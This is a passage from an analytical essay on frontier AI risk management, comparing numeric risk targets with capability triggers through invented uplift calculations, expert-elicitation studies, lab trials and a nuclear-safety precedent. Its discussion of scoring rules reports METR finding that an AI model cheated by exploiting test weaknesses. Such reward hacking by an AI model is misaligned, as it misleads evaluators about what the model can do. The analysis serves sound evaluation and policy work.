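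Koessler and colleagues want the target to inform these choices but not determine them. A company might leave a trigger unchanged even after estimating that it allows more risk than the target, because the ability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. They think the target could also guide individual decisions. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the target, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

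This gives developers most of what they ask for. Koessler and colleagues accept the Forum's main reason for avoiding risk targets and agree that capability tests give much less uncertain results. A developer could follow their advice in full and still use capability triggers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The new steps would be to state the maximum risk it had in mind and work out whether its triggers were consistent with that figure.

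The Forum's complaint that risk targets are "currently challenging to implement" applies less to this limited use. An estimate too rough to decide whether to release a model may still show that one trigger allows a hundred times more risk than another. Estimating risk might even benefit developers. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. This can make triggers too strict, for example when the people who would misuse an ability have no access to the model.

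Koessler and colleagues want numeric risk targets to play a larger part in decisions as risk estimates improve. To improve the estimates, they ask companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm.

### From a target to a trigger: an invented example

The following figures are all invented. Suppose that five groups a year attempt a certain kind of biological attack without help from AI, and that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is

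5 × 0.001 = 0.005 a year

or a yearly risk of about 0.5%. A developer decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to this risk, which brings the permitted total to 0.6%. If the number of attempts stays at five, each attempt may have at most a

0.006 ÷ 5 = 0.0012

chance of success, or 0.12%. The permitted uplift is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.1 = 1.2. The model may make an attacker 1.2 times as likely to succeed as before, and no more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same ratio, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, under the name "efficacy uplift".

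The developer now needs a test. It can't have volunteers attempt the attack, and even if they attempted a harmless substitute, the success rates would be too low to measure. A trial would need more than 400,000 volunteers in each group to distinguish 0.12% from 0.1% by the usual statistical standards.

Instead, the developer can test one step. Suppose its risk model breaks the attack into several steps, and the AI model helps only with a difficult laboratory procedure that 25% of novices can complete on their own. An attacker has to complete every step, so the probabilities multiply, and making this step 1.2 times as likely to succeed does the same for the whole attack. The limit for the step is 1.2 × 25% = 30%. The developer can now write its capability trigger:

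*The model crosses the trigger if more than 30% of novices complete a harmless procedure of the same difficulty with its help, compared with 25% without it.*

Evaluators can then run the trial and compare the result with 30%, without estimating the risk of an attack. Detecting a difference this small would take about 1,250 volunteers in each group. This is still a capability trigger, but unlike a promise to act on "meaningful" help to novices, it has a figure and a reason for it. If the model helped with two steps, each would need a stricter limit, because making both 1.1 times as likely to succeed would multiply the overall chance of success by 1.21.

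The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes a similar assumption when estimating the yearly risk from an AI assistant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) allows for extra attempts in its estimates of cyber harm. It assumes that AI draws less-skilled attackers to the most difficult intrusions, and that most of them fail but they still cause some additional harm. In the invented example, a sixth attempt each year with the usual 0.1% chance of success would use up the whole allowance, even if the model gave no uplift to anyone else. A developer would therefore need to track the number of attempts as well as the uplift. The permitted uplift also depends heavily on the baseline figures.

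### SaferAI's binding version

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at SaferAI, start from the same idea but give the number more weight. Under their framework, a developer commits in advance to a maximum level of risk, called a risk tolerance, and translates this limit into things it can measure.

The developer begins by stating its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as the probability of a given amount of harm within a fixed period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. Where the amount is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario in words but must still give its probability. One of their examples allows at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance,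 but want developers to set their own until regulators do.

The developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget and divide it among dangers. A company that wants to build a strong programming model might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other harms. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar division in the US space industry, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to their sum.

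The developer then builds risk models and uses them to choose what Campos and colleagues call key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger. The most important indicators are the AI model's capabilities, but events outside the company, such as an increase in criminals' use of language models, can also be indicators.

Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey to connect an indicator with a probability. In such a survey, experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The developer might ask them which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a benchmark, and a score on it would be evidence about real-world harm, unlike a pass mark on an ordinary programming test.

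The developer also needs key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. These could include the number of times a month that users get past the model's restrictions, or a security grade for protection against theft. For a given risk tolerance and level of capability, the risk model determines how good the safeguards must be.

The invented example can illustrate this. Suppose safeguards stop some attackers from getting any help from the model, while the rest get the full uplift. The added risk is then

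0.5% × (uplift − 1) × share of attackers who get help

and the developer has to keep it at or below 0.1 percentage points.

| Uplift without safeguards | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1 percentage points | None |
| 1.5 | 0.25 percentage points | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 percentage points | 80% |
| 3 | 1 percentage point | 90% |
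| 5 | 2 percentage points | 95% |

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, its developer must maintain a certain level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, a developer that can't meet the requirement for safeguards must pause development until it can. Koessler and colleagues would give companies more discretion, letting them keep a trigger even after finding that it allowed too much risk. Campos and colleagues try to limit the burden by moving most of the work to before the final training run. While still planning, a company can set its risk tolerance, build its risk models and predict which capabilities will appear. During training, it then has to measure the indicators and look for dangers that the risk models missed.

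The binding rule depends on calculating whether a given level of safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance, but Campos and colleagues write that current methods can't show this rigorously. They attach a similar warning to their Cybench example. For very capable models, they also want positive evidence of safety from methods that did not exist in early 2025. A developer that took the rule literally would have to either stop whenever it couldn't prove its safeguards were sufficient or accept a rough estimate as proof.

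SaferAI replies that risk estimates improve once people have to produce them. Its blog post cites nuclear power, where early estimates were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and refine the estimates with regulators.

Researchers have since worked on the poorly understood link between capabilities and harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks risk down into quantities such as the number of attacks each actor makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works and the damage from a successful attack. These are first estimated for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how they would change if attackers had a model with given benchmark results. A computer draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk for each, which produces a spread of possible risks. A developer with a risk target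 would therefore also have to say whether the average or, for example, 95% of the spread must fall below the target.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an arrangement in which developers model the risks and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed beforehand, so that a company could not waive its own limit. The paper also calls for new kinds of AI system that engineers could prove safe, on the grounds that risk estimates alone will probably not be enough for systems whose workings nobody specified by hand.

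Developers' policies fall well short of the SaferAI framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 16% on turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds. The company had described benchmarks that could serve as risk indicators but had not said what scores would make it act.

### Numbers for Anthropic's safety levels

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had suggested figures almost a year before the SaferAI framework appeared. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) examined the safety levels in Anthropic's policy of the time. A model reached the third level if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic provisionally described the fourth level as including cases where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways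 and colleagues objected that experts could easily disagree about whether a model met these descriptions.

In a survey of other industries, the highest tolerated frequency for events with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Drawing on this survey, the researchers tentatively suggested that a company start level four at a frequency in this range and level three at a frequency a hundred times lower. For example, a company that started level four at 1 in 10,000 a year would start level three at 1 in 1,000,000.

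These figures apply to the risk before safeguards. A model would reach level four if it posed a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 with no protection in place, and the company could still release it once it had the safeguards for that level. The figures therefore don't represent the amount of risk that the Institute thought the public should bear. They are also stricter than they look, because industrial regulators normally judge a plant with its safety systems working, and many plants would presumably fail their targets without them.

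Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic's levels probably allowed more risk than this. Under the provisional description of level four, a model would reach that level only when the risk from AI in an area matched the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1%. On that estimate, AI could add another percentage point before a model reached level four, which is a hundred times the highest figure in the survey.

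A trigger of this kind also allows AI to add more risk when the baseline is higher. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, AI could add another 10 percentage points. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore wanted companies to limit the absolute amount of risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues agree, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

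### Acceptance criteria in 2026

Two years after these proposals, developers still mostly used capability triggers to decide whether a risk was acceptable, according to a literature review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They criticise this practice because a capability trigger mainly captures the possibility of harm and often leaves out who might attack and under what conditions. A company has trouble justifying its choice of safeguards when the trigger isn't linked to a particular accident or attack.

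They found no common practice on marginal risk either. Developers compare a new model with human performance, with the world at an earlier date, or with their previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators also use a comparison, requiring a new system to be no riskier than the state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues share the Forum's worry about "risk creep" because the baselines for AI keep shifting.

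Companies also apply their triggers differently. Some use them to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, while others use them to decide when to move to the next set of safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing and safeguards that attackers get around. In the invented example, a developer could add a margin by setting its trigger at an uplift of 1.1, so that it acted when 27.5% of novices completed the procedure rather than waiting until 30% did.

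No one has settled how to combine different risks. Developers usually judge each danger separately, but five dangers that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk would together add about 0.5. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express in the same units as deaths or economic damage. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

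The paper lists how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem, and classifies it as a "misalignment with or challenges to traditional risk management". That label covers both the possibility that developers may have departed from good practice and the possibility that established methods may not fit AI. Papadatos, who co-led the SaferAI framework, is one of the paper's authors, though the paper notes that being an author does not imply agreement with all of it.

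Researchers who favour numbers are still comparing ways to produce them. Jackson and Raman (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading proposals. One is to estimate risk from selected scenarios. The other is to set thresholds with a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects in which new evidence about one factor changes the probabilities of the others. The workshop and later analysis left open how to structure the models, combine different kinds of evidence and check the results. Jackson and Raman argue that progress will also require independent evaluation, disclosure with different levels of detail for different audiences, and institutions that can keep the risk models up to date.

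## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough

The Frontier Model Forum's most direct objection to risk targets is that the methods for estimating AI risk are immature. The researchers who want targets agree, so the question is which decisions a rough estimate can support. It may be enough to compare two dangers. But if a developer has promised to stop at a yearly risk of 1 in 500, and its estimate of 1 in 400 could be off by a factor of ten, it can't tell whether it has reached that limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that the more a decision relies on risk estimates, the more reliable those estimates should be.

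### Where the uncertainty comes from

Analysts would normally start from past incidents, but they have almost no record of mass-casualty attacks involving AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years is itself evidence, because it puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, however. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, the probability of 30 years without one would be

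0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Thirty years without such an event are therefore good evidence that its chance is below 10% a year. To show in the same way that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 a year, we would need about 3,000 years without one, and most of those years would be from before AI existed.

Cyberattacks are much more common. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work the same paper describes, drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. They picked out typical attacks and measured how much AI reduces the cost of the most demanding steps. But even a long list of incidents leaves out a lot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet or never notice the attack. Ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 2,000, so the chance of success could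 be 50% or 0.5%.

Rare, extreme events cause a separate problem because they can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, but an analyst who had seen only the 99 ordinary attacks would put it at $1 million. SaferAI's cyber report did not model such extremes separately. It asked experts for a range around the average, and it describes this as hard to do by intuition when the worst cases matter so much. It adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is also the form a risk target takes.

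Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware gang Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI leaves new defences out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. If that expectation is wrong, the models will overestimate the risk.

The range of things people can do with a frontier model makes risk even harder to estimate. In an example from the cyber report, analysts want to know whether AI will lead unskilled hackers to attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, the baseline is zero. Calculating an uplift would mean dividing by zero, so the analysts have to guess the number of future attempts from scratch. The report says that a different method would be needed for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Ziosi and colleagues note that there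 is also no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI systems.

Finally, no single organisation has all the information. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. In the invented biological example, the developer could measure the uplift but would have to guess the number of attempts. An intelligence agency might estimate that number better but would know less about the model. Sharing more data would help with this problem, but not with the lack of past catastrophes.

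### What one unknown does to the limit

In that example, the developer let its model add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a successful attack. It assumed five attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the number of attempts is n instead, the permitted uplift is

1 + 0.1% ÷ (n × 0.1%) = 1 + 1/n

The table shows how this changes the trigger. The third column applies the uplift to the laboratory step that 25% of novices can complete on their own. The last column gives the approximate size of a trial that could detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

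| Attempts a year | Permitted uplift | Novices who may complete the step with the model's help | Volunteers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 55 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 30% | 1,250 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 26% | 30,000 |

Because attacks are attempted in secret, a developer could honestly guess that there is one attempt a year or that there are twenty-five. If there is one, the model could double an attacker's chance of success and stay within the limit. If there are twenty-five, it could raise that chance by only 4%, and the developer would need a trial of about 60,000 people to detect an increase that small.

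The permitted uplift depends just as much on the chance that each attempt succeeds. With five attempts a year, the permitted uplift would be 3 if that chance were 0.01%, but only 1.02 if the chance were 1%.

SaferAI's reply that every capability trigger already implies a level of risk also applies to this seemingly strong argument against risk targets. Suppose the developer sets no risk target and adopts a trigger at an uplift of 1.2. A model just below the trigger would add 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk if there is one attempt a year, 0.1 if there are five and 0.5 if there are twenty-five. The developer knows exactly when it will act, but because it doesn't know how many attempts there will be, it doesn't know how much risk it is accepting.

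I think the risk researchers' reply refutes the idea that capability triggers avoid the problem of estimating risk. It doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk well enough to enforce a limit.

 

The reply also matters less when safeguards are cheap. A developer that can block dangerous requests cheaply has good reason to do so whether the added risk is 0.02 or 0.5 percentage points. The size of the risk matters most when safeguards are expensive or would delay a release.

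In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI says it thinks some companies may already estimate risks internally but keep the results to themselves because "numbers seem unserious". SaferAI offers no evidence for this, and developers have not stated this motive themselves.

### What happens when experts give numbers

Several groups have tried to produce estimates despite these problems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested whether cybersecurity experts could turn a benchmark result into a probability. They gave the experts a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and asked how likely the group was to complete one step of the attack, developing and deploying working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had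 put the chance without AI at 25%.

The researchers then showed the experts five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per task, including a short discussion, after which they could revise their answers.

Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those because they had misunderstood the questions. On average, the experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

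The experts had worked in two separate groups, and their individual answers show how far the groups drifted apart:

| Hardest task the model can solve (time taken by the fastest human team) | Final answers, group A | Final answers, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

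Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas developing real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. Because the groups disagreed about what the same test results implied about crime, more tests of the same kind would not settle the question. Murray and colleagues suggest trials that measure the steps of an attack more directly.

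The difference would change how effective a developer's safeguards must be to meet a risk target. For the hardest task, group B's answer implies an uplift of about 1.5, and group A's implies about 3. In the invented biological example, safeguards would have to stop 60% of attackers with the lower uplift and 90% with the higher one.

The workshop was small and short, and some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards. SaferAI used a more thorough method for its later cyber report. It built nine risk models covering different attackers and targets, and approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The experts worked on only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and then revise them after an online discussion.

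Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. They compared its answers with the human ones on the ransomware model. For probabilities, such as the chance that a given step succeeds, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these figures together, the estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold between the two sets of answers.

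The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, and some did so consistently while others hardly did at all. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI model was.

The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might hinder the attackers. But part of the apparent fall came from the way the estimates were made, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the most damaging possibilities and lowered the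 average.

The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Campos and Papadatos are among its authors, so the leading advocates of a binding limit don't think their own estimates are ready to enforce one. The report does say the results can help people set priorities, and the comparison between human and simulated experts supports this. The estimates differ most on how many people attack and how much damage they do, which suggests that researchers should concentrate on those two questions.

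### When a rough estimate is enough

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

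The two medians differ by 1.2 percentage points, which is the experts' estimate of the effect of AI. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's survey of other industries, the highest tolerated frequency for events with 1,000 or more deaths was 1 in 10,000 a year. The experts' estimate is 120 times as high, for an event at least a hundred times as deadly. Even if the experts overestimated the effect a hundredfold, the true figure would still exceed that limit.

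An estimate this far above a limit can be useful even if it is very inaccurate. The objection that risk estimates are too rough is strongest when the estimate is close to the limit, where a small error would reverse the decision. But the study doesn't rule out an error of more than a hundredfold. The experts were judging an extremely rare event under hypothetical conditions, and a median can hide a lot of disagreement. Their estimate is a good reason to look for stronger safeguards and more evidence, but a company could reasonably dispute that it justifies an automatic halt.

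Another way to deal with rough estimates is to avoid claiming too much precision. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method used for nuclear plants, to AI. They place the likelihood of a harm in a broad band that spans orders of magnitude, and combine it with the severity of the harm to reach one of ten risk levels. They estimate the likelihood as

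P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 1/2, 1/50 and 1/100 gives 1 in 10,000. If each value could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of up to 27 in either direction, so a single precise figure would be misleading.

Bands show this uncertainty, but it's still hard to judge whether a risk close to a limit exceeds it. A developer whose estimate falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 can't tell whether the risk is above or below a limit of 1 in 500. The developer could set its limit at the edge of a band instead, but experts might then disagree about which band is right.

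Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as probabilities. The case for numbers is that they are easier to prove wrong. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime, almost any outcome could fit that prediction. If it predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays level, its risk model clearly needs revising. Checking predictions this way works better for cybercrime, where damage accumulates every year, than for biological attacks.

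### What a laboratory trial can settle

Trials can replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures. However, novices with access were more likely to get through the intermediate steps, and the probability that this effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

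The researchers estimated an uplift of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, the models made novices less likely to succeed, and at the high end they more than doubled their chances. Suppose a developer used these figures in the invented example, with five attempts a year and an allowance of 0.1 percentage points:

| Uplift | Change in yearly risk | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
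|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.13 percentage points | None |
| 1.4 | +0.2 percentage points | 50% |
| 2.62 | +0.81 percentage points | 88% |

The same trial result could come from a model that reduces the risk or from one that adds eight times the permitted amount. The calculation also assumes that AI helps with only one step of the attack. If it gave the same uplift on three steps, the interval for the whole attack would run from 0.4 to 18.

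A developer with a risk target would therefore need a rule for handling such an interval. If it used the central estimate, it would have to add safeguards that stop half the attackers, but it might badly underestimate the danger. If it used the upper end, it would be better protected against that mistake but might spend heavily on safeguards for a harmless model. Using the upper end would also give the developer a reason to run larger trials, because more data would narrow the interval. Even if the model gave no help, a trial would need roughly 1,800 participants to bring the upper end down to 1.2. By the time such a trial ended, the developer might well have released a more capable model.

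The trial did influence expert opinion. Active Site, which ran it, had asked forecasters to predict the results and say how these would change their views of biological risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the results and how much from seeing the other forecasts. Nor does agreement prove accuracy. In the malware study, members of each group largely agreed with one another on the hardest task, but at least one group must have been wrong.

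### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI also replies that nuclear engineers, too, began with poor estimates and improved them by publishing them. The best-known early attempt is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, combined the probabilities of the individual failures, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

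Nobody could check this figure directly. Showing that the chance was below 1 in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, by the reasoning applied to biological attacks above, and American companies had only a few hundred reactor-years of experience. Like AI developers, the nuclear engineers of 1975 had to estimate the probability of a disaster from the steps that lead to it.

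The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their margins of error were "greatly understated". It blamed this partly on inadequate data and partly on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems at once. It still considered the basic method sound and recommended that the commission use it more widely.

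In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary rather than make the study's numbers binding. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so it had found a real weakness even though its probabilities were unreliable. In 1995 the commission adopted a general policy of using risk assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its existing engineering rules.

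This history supports SaferAI's claim that poor estimates can be worth making. It gives less support to a binding limit, because the commission took two decades to adopt that policy and even then didn't let the estimates replace its other safety requirements. It is a better precedent for the more cautious advice of Koessler and colleagues.

Rasmussen's team also had component failure rates for many of the steps. Similar data could exist for some steps in an AI risk model. A developer can measure how often its filters miss a dangerous request, and a trial can measure how many novices complete a procedure. But no test will show how many people will attempt an attack next year. New AI models may also make existing measurements out of date much faster than new pump designs would.

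Common-cause failures may also be harder to estimate for AI. Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards stop 90% of attackers. If someone then publishes a way around them, every attacker can use it, and the figure could drop to almost nothing within a day. A risk estimate that treated each attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards as independent would miss this, much as early reactor studies could miss a fire that disabled several safety systems together.

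## Whether capability triggers are easier to check

Suppose a developer announces that its model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the true chance is 1 in 50. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99% at the announced rate and still 90% at the true rate, so outsiders who rely on the track record may take a long time to discover the mistake.

A test of a model's abilities gives a result much sooner, before the developer releases the model. An outside group with the same model and questions can repeat the test to check the score. The safety framework also ties the finding to a response, so when a model crosses a trigger, staff know which safeguards to prepare. These advantages are the best argument for OpenAI's preference for thresholds it can measure.

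A capability trigger usually describes an ability, so someone has to decide whether a test score shows that the model has it. Magic avoided this problem by setting its trigger at a score of 50% on a coding benchmark. Anyone can check that score, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. When a developer chooses an ability close to the harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, no single score is enough to decide whether a model has it.

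### The temptation to report a low risk

A ceiling on risk also gives a company a reason to lower its estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn. The estimate depends on many judgements, and small changes that each look reasonable can add up. Suppose a risk model multiplies five probabilities, and the analysts set each one a quarter below their honest best guess. Then

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

so the result is about a quarter of the honest one, and a risk of 1 in 200 becomes roughly 1 in 840. An outsider who examined the five figures one at a time might not object to any of them. Koessler and colleagues expect the temptation to be weaker, though still present, if the company uses its risk target only to set triggers, because the link between an estimate and a particular release is then less obvious.

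Their remedies include checks by regulators and having a different specialist assess each step of an attack, so that none of them can easily work out which answer would bring the total below the ceiling. They also suggest that companies bring in more outside assessors, with more varied backgrounds.

The company could still influence the result if it chose the assessors. The two groups of experts in Murray and colleagues' malware study disagreed widely about the strongest models. A company that knew which experts tended to give higher or lower estimates could get the answer it wanted without asking anyone to change theirs. It could also lower the total by adding steps. If attackers complete an extra step four times out of five, including it lowers the total by a fifth, whether or not they need that step. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the assessors and fixing the steps.

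A test score should be harder to shade than a probability. How much harder depends on the choices that testers make.

### How testers can change a score

In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes its 2024 review of the first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, including chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons step by step before it answers) and best-of-N (the model gets several attempts and the best one counts). Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

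The effect of such a choice can be large. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of attempts. If it gets 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Both 10% and 88% are correct measurements of the same model. The 88% figure is relevant to an attacker who can recognise a correct solution, and the 10% figure to one who can't.

Anthropic had also promised to test early enough to leave a safety buffer, so that a model that triggered a warning would still be some distance from a dangerous ability. It had set the buffer at a sixfold increase in scale. In one area, its tests weren't designed to show whether a model had that buffer, and Anthropic concluded that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It dropped the figure from the policy.

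METR's 2026 measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, varied much more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. It reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test to get a passing result instead of doing the task.

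To see how a scoring rule can matter so much, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a given length, completing 8 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing the other 6.

| Treatment of the 6 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 out of 20, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 8 out of 14, or 57% |
| Count them as successes | 14 out of 20, or 70% |

The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks if the testers count cheating as failure, and longer under either of the other rules. No rule is simply correct, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to do the task honestly.

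Suppose a developer set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below it by the lowest figure and far above it by the other two. An outsider could repeat the test, get identical results and still not know whether the model had crossed the trigger. The developer could write a scoring rule into its policy beforehand, but only for the kinds of cheating it had thought of.

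METR's highest figure is more than 20 times its lowest, a wider spread than the tenfold difference that could arise between SaferAI's human and simulated experts. Hours and estimates of risk aren't directly comparable, though. METR's spread is also much easier to trace, because it comes from one choice that anyone can see and dispute, while the experts' disagreement came from dozens of separate guesses. Tests therefore still have an advantage here, as long as the testers publish their scoring rules.

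### Anthropic's biological trigger

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a trigger for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. According to the text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. These people would have money and up to a year, but would start without specialist knowledge.

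Nobody can safely run that comparison in full, so developers test parts of it. Anthropic used uplift multiples to judge biological risk in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. An uplift multiple is the average score of participants who used the model divided by the average score of those who didn't.

A multiple that compares participants' scores with and without the model depends heavily on the task. If participants without the model score 25%, the multiple can't exceed 4, even if everyone with the model gets full marks. On a harder task where they score 5%, it could reach 20. A developer that promised to act at a multiple of 5 would never have to act if it tested only the easier task. In small trials, one person's result can also change the multiple substantially. If 5 out of 10 people succeed with the model and 2 out of 10 without it, the multiple is 2.5, but one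 more success in the second group would reduce it to about 1.7.

The developer must also decide how large a multiple is too large, and it can't determine that from the trial. In the invented biological example, the limit of 1.2 came from an assumed number of attacks, an assumed chance of success and a decision about how much extra risk to accept. A company can choose a limit without writing down these assumptions, but then it can't explain why it chose a limit of 5 rather than 2.

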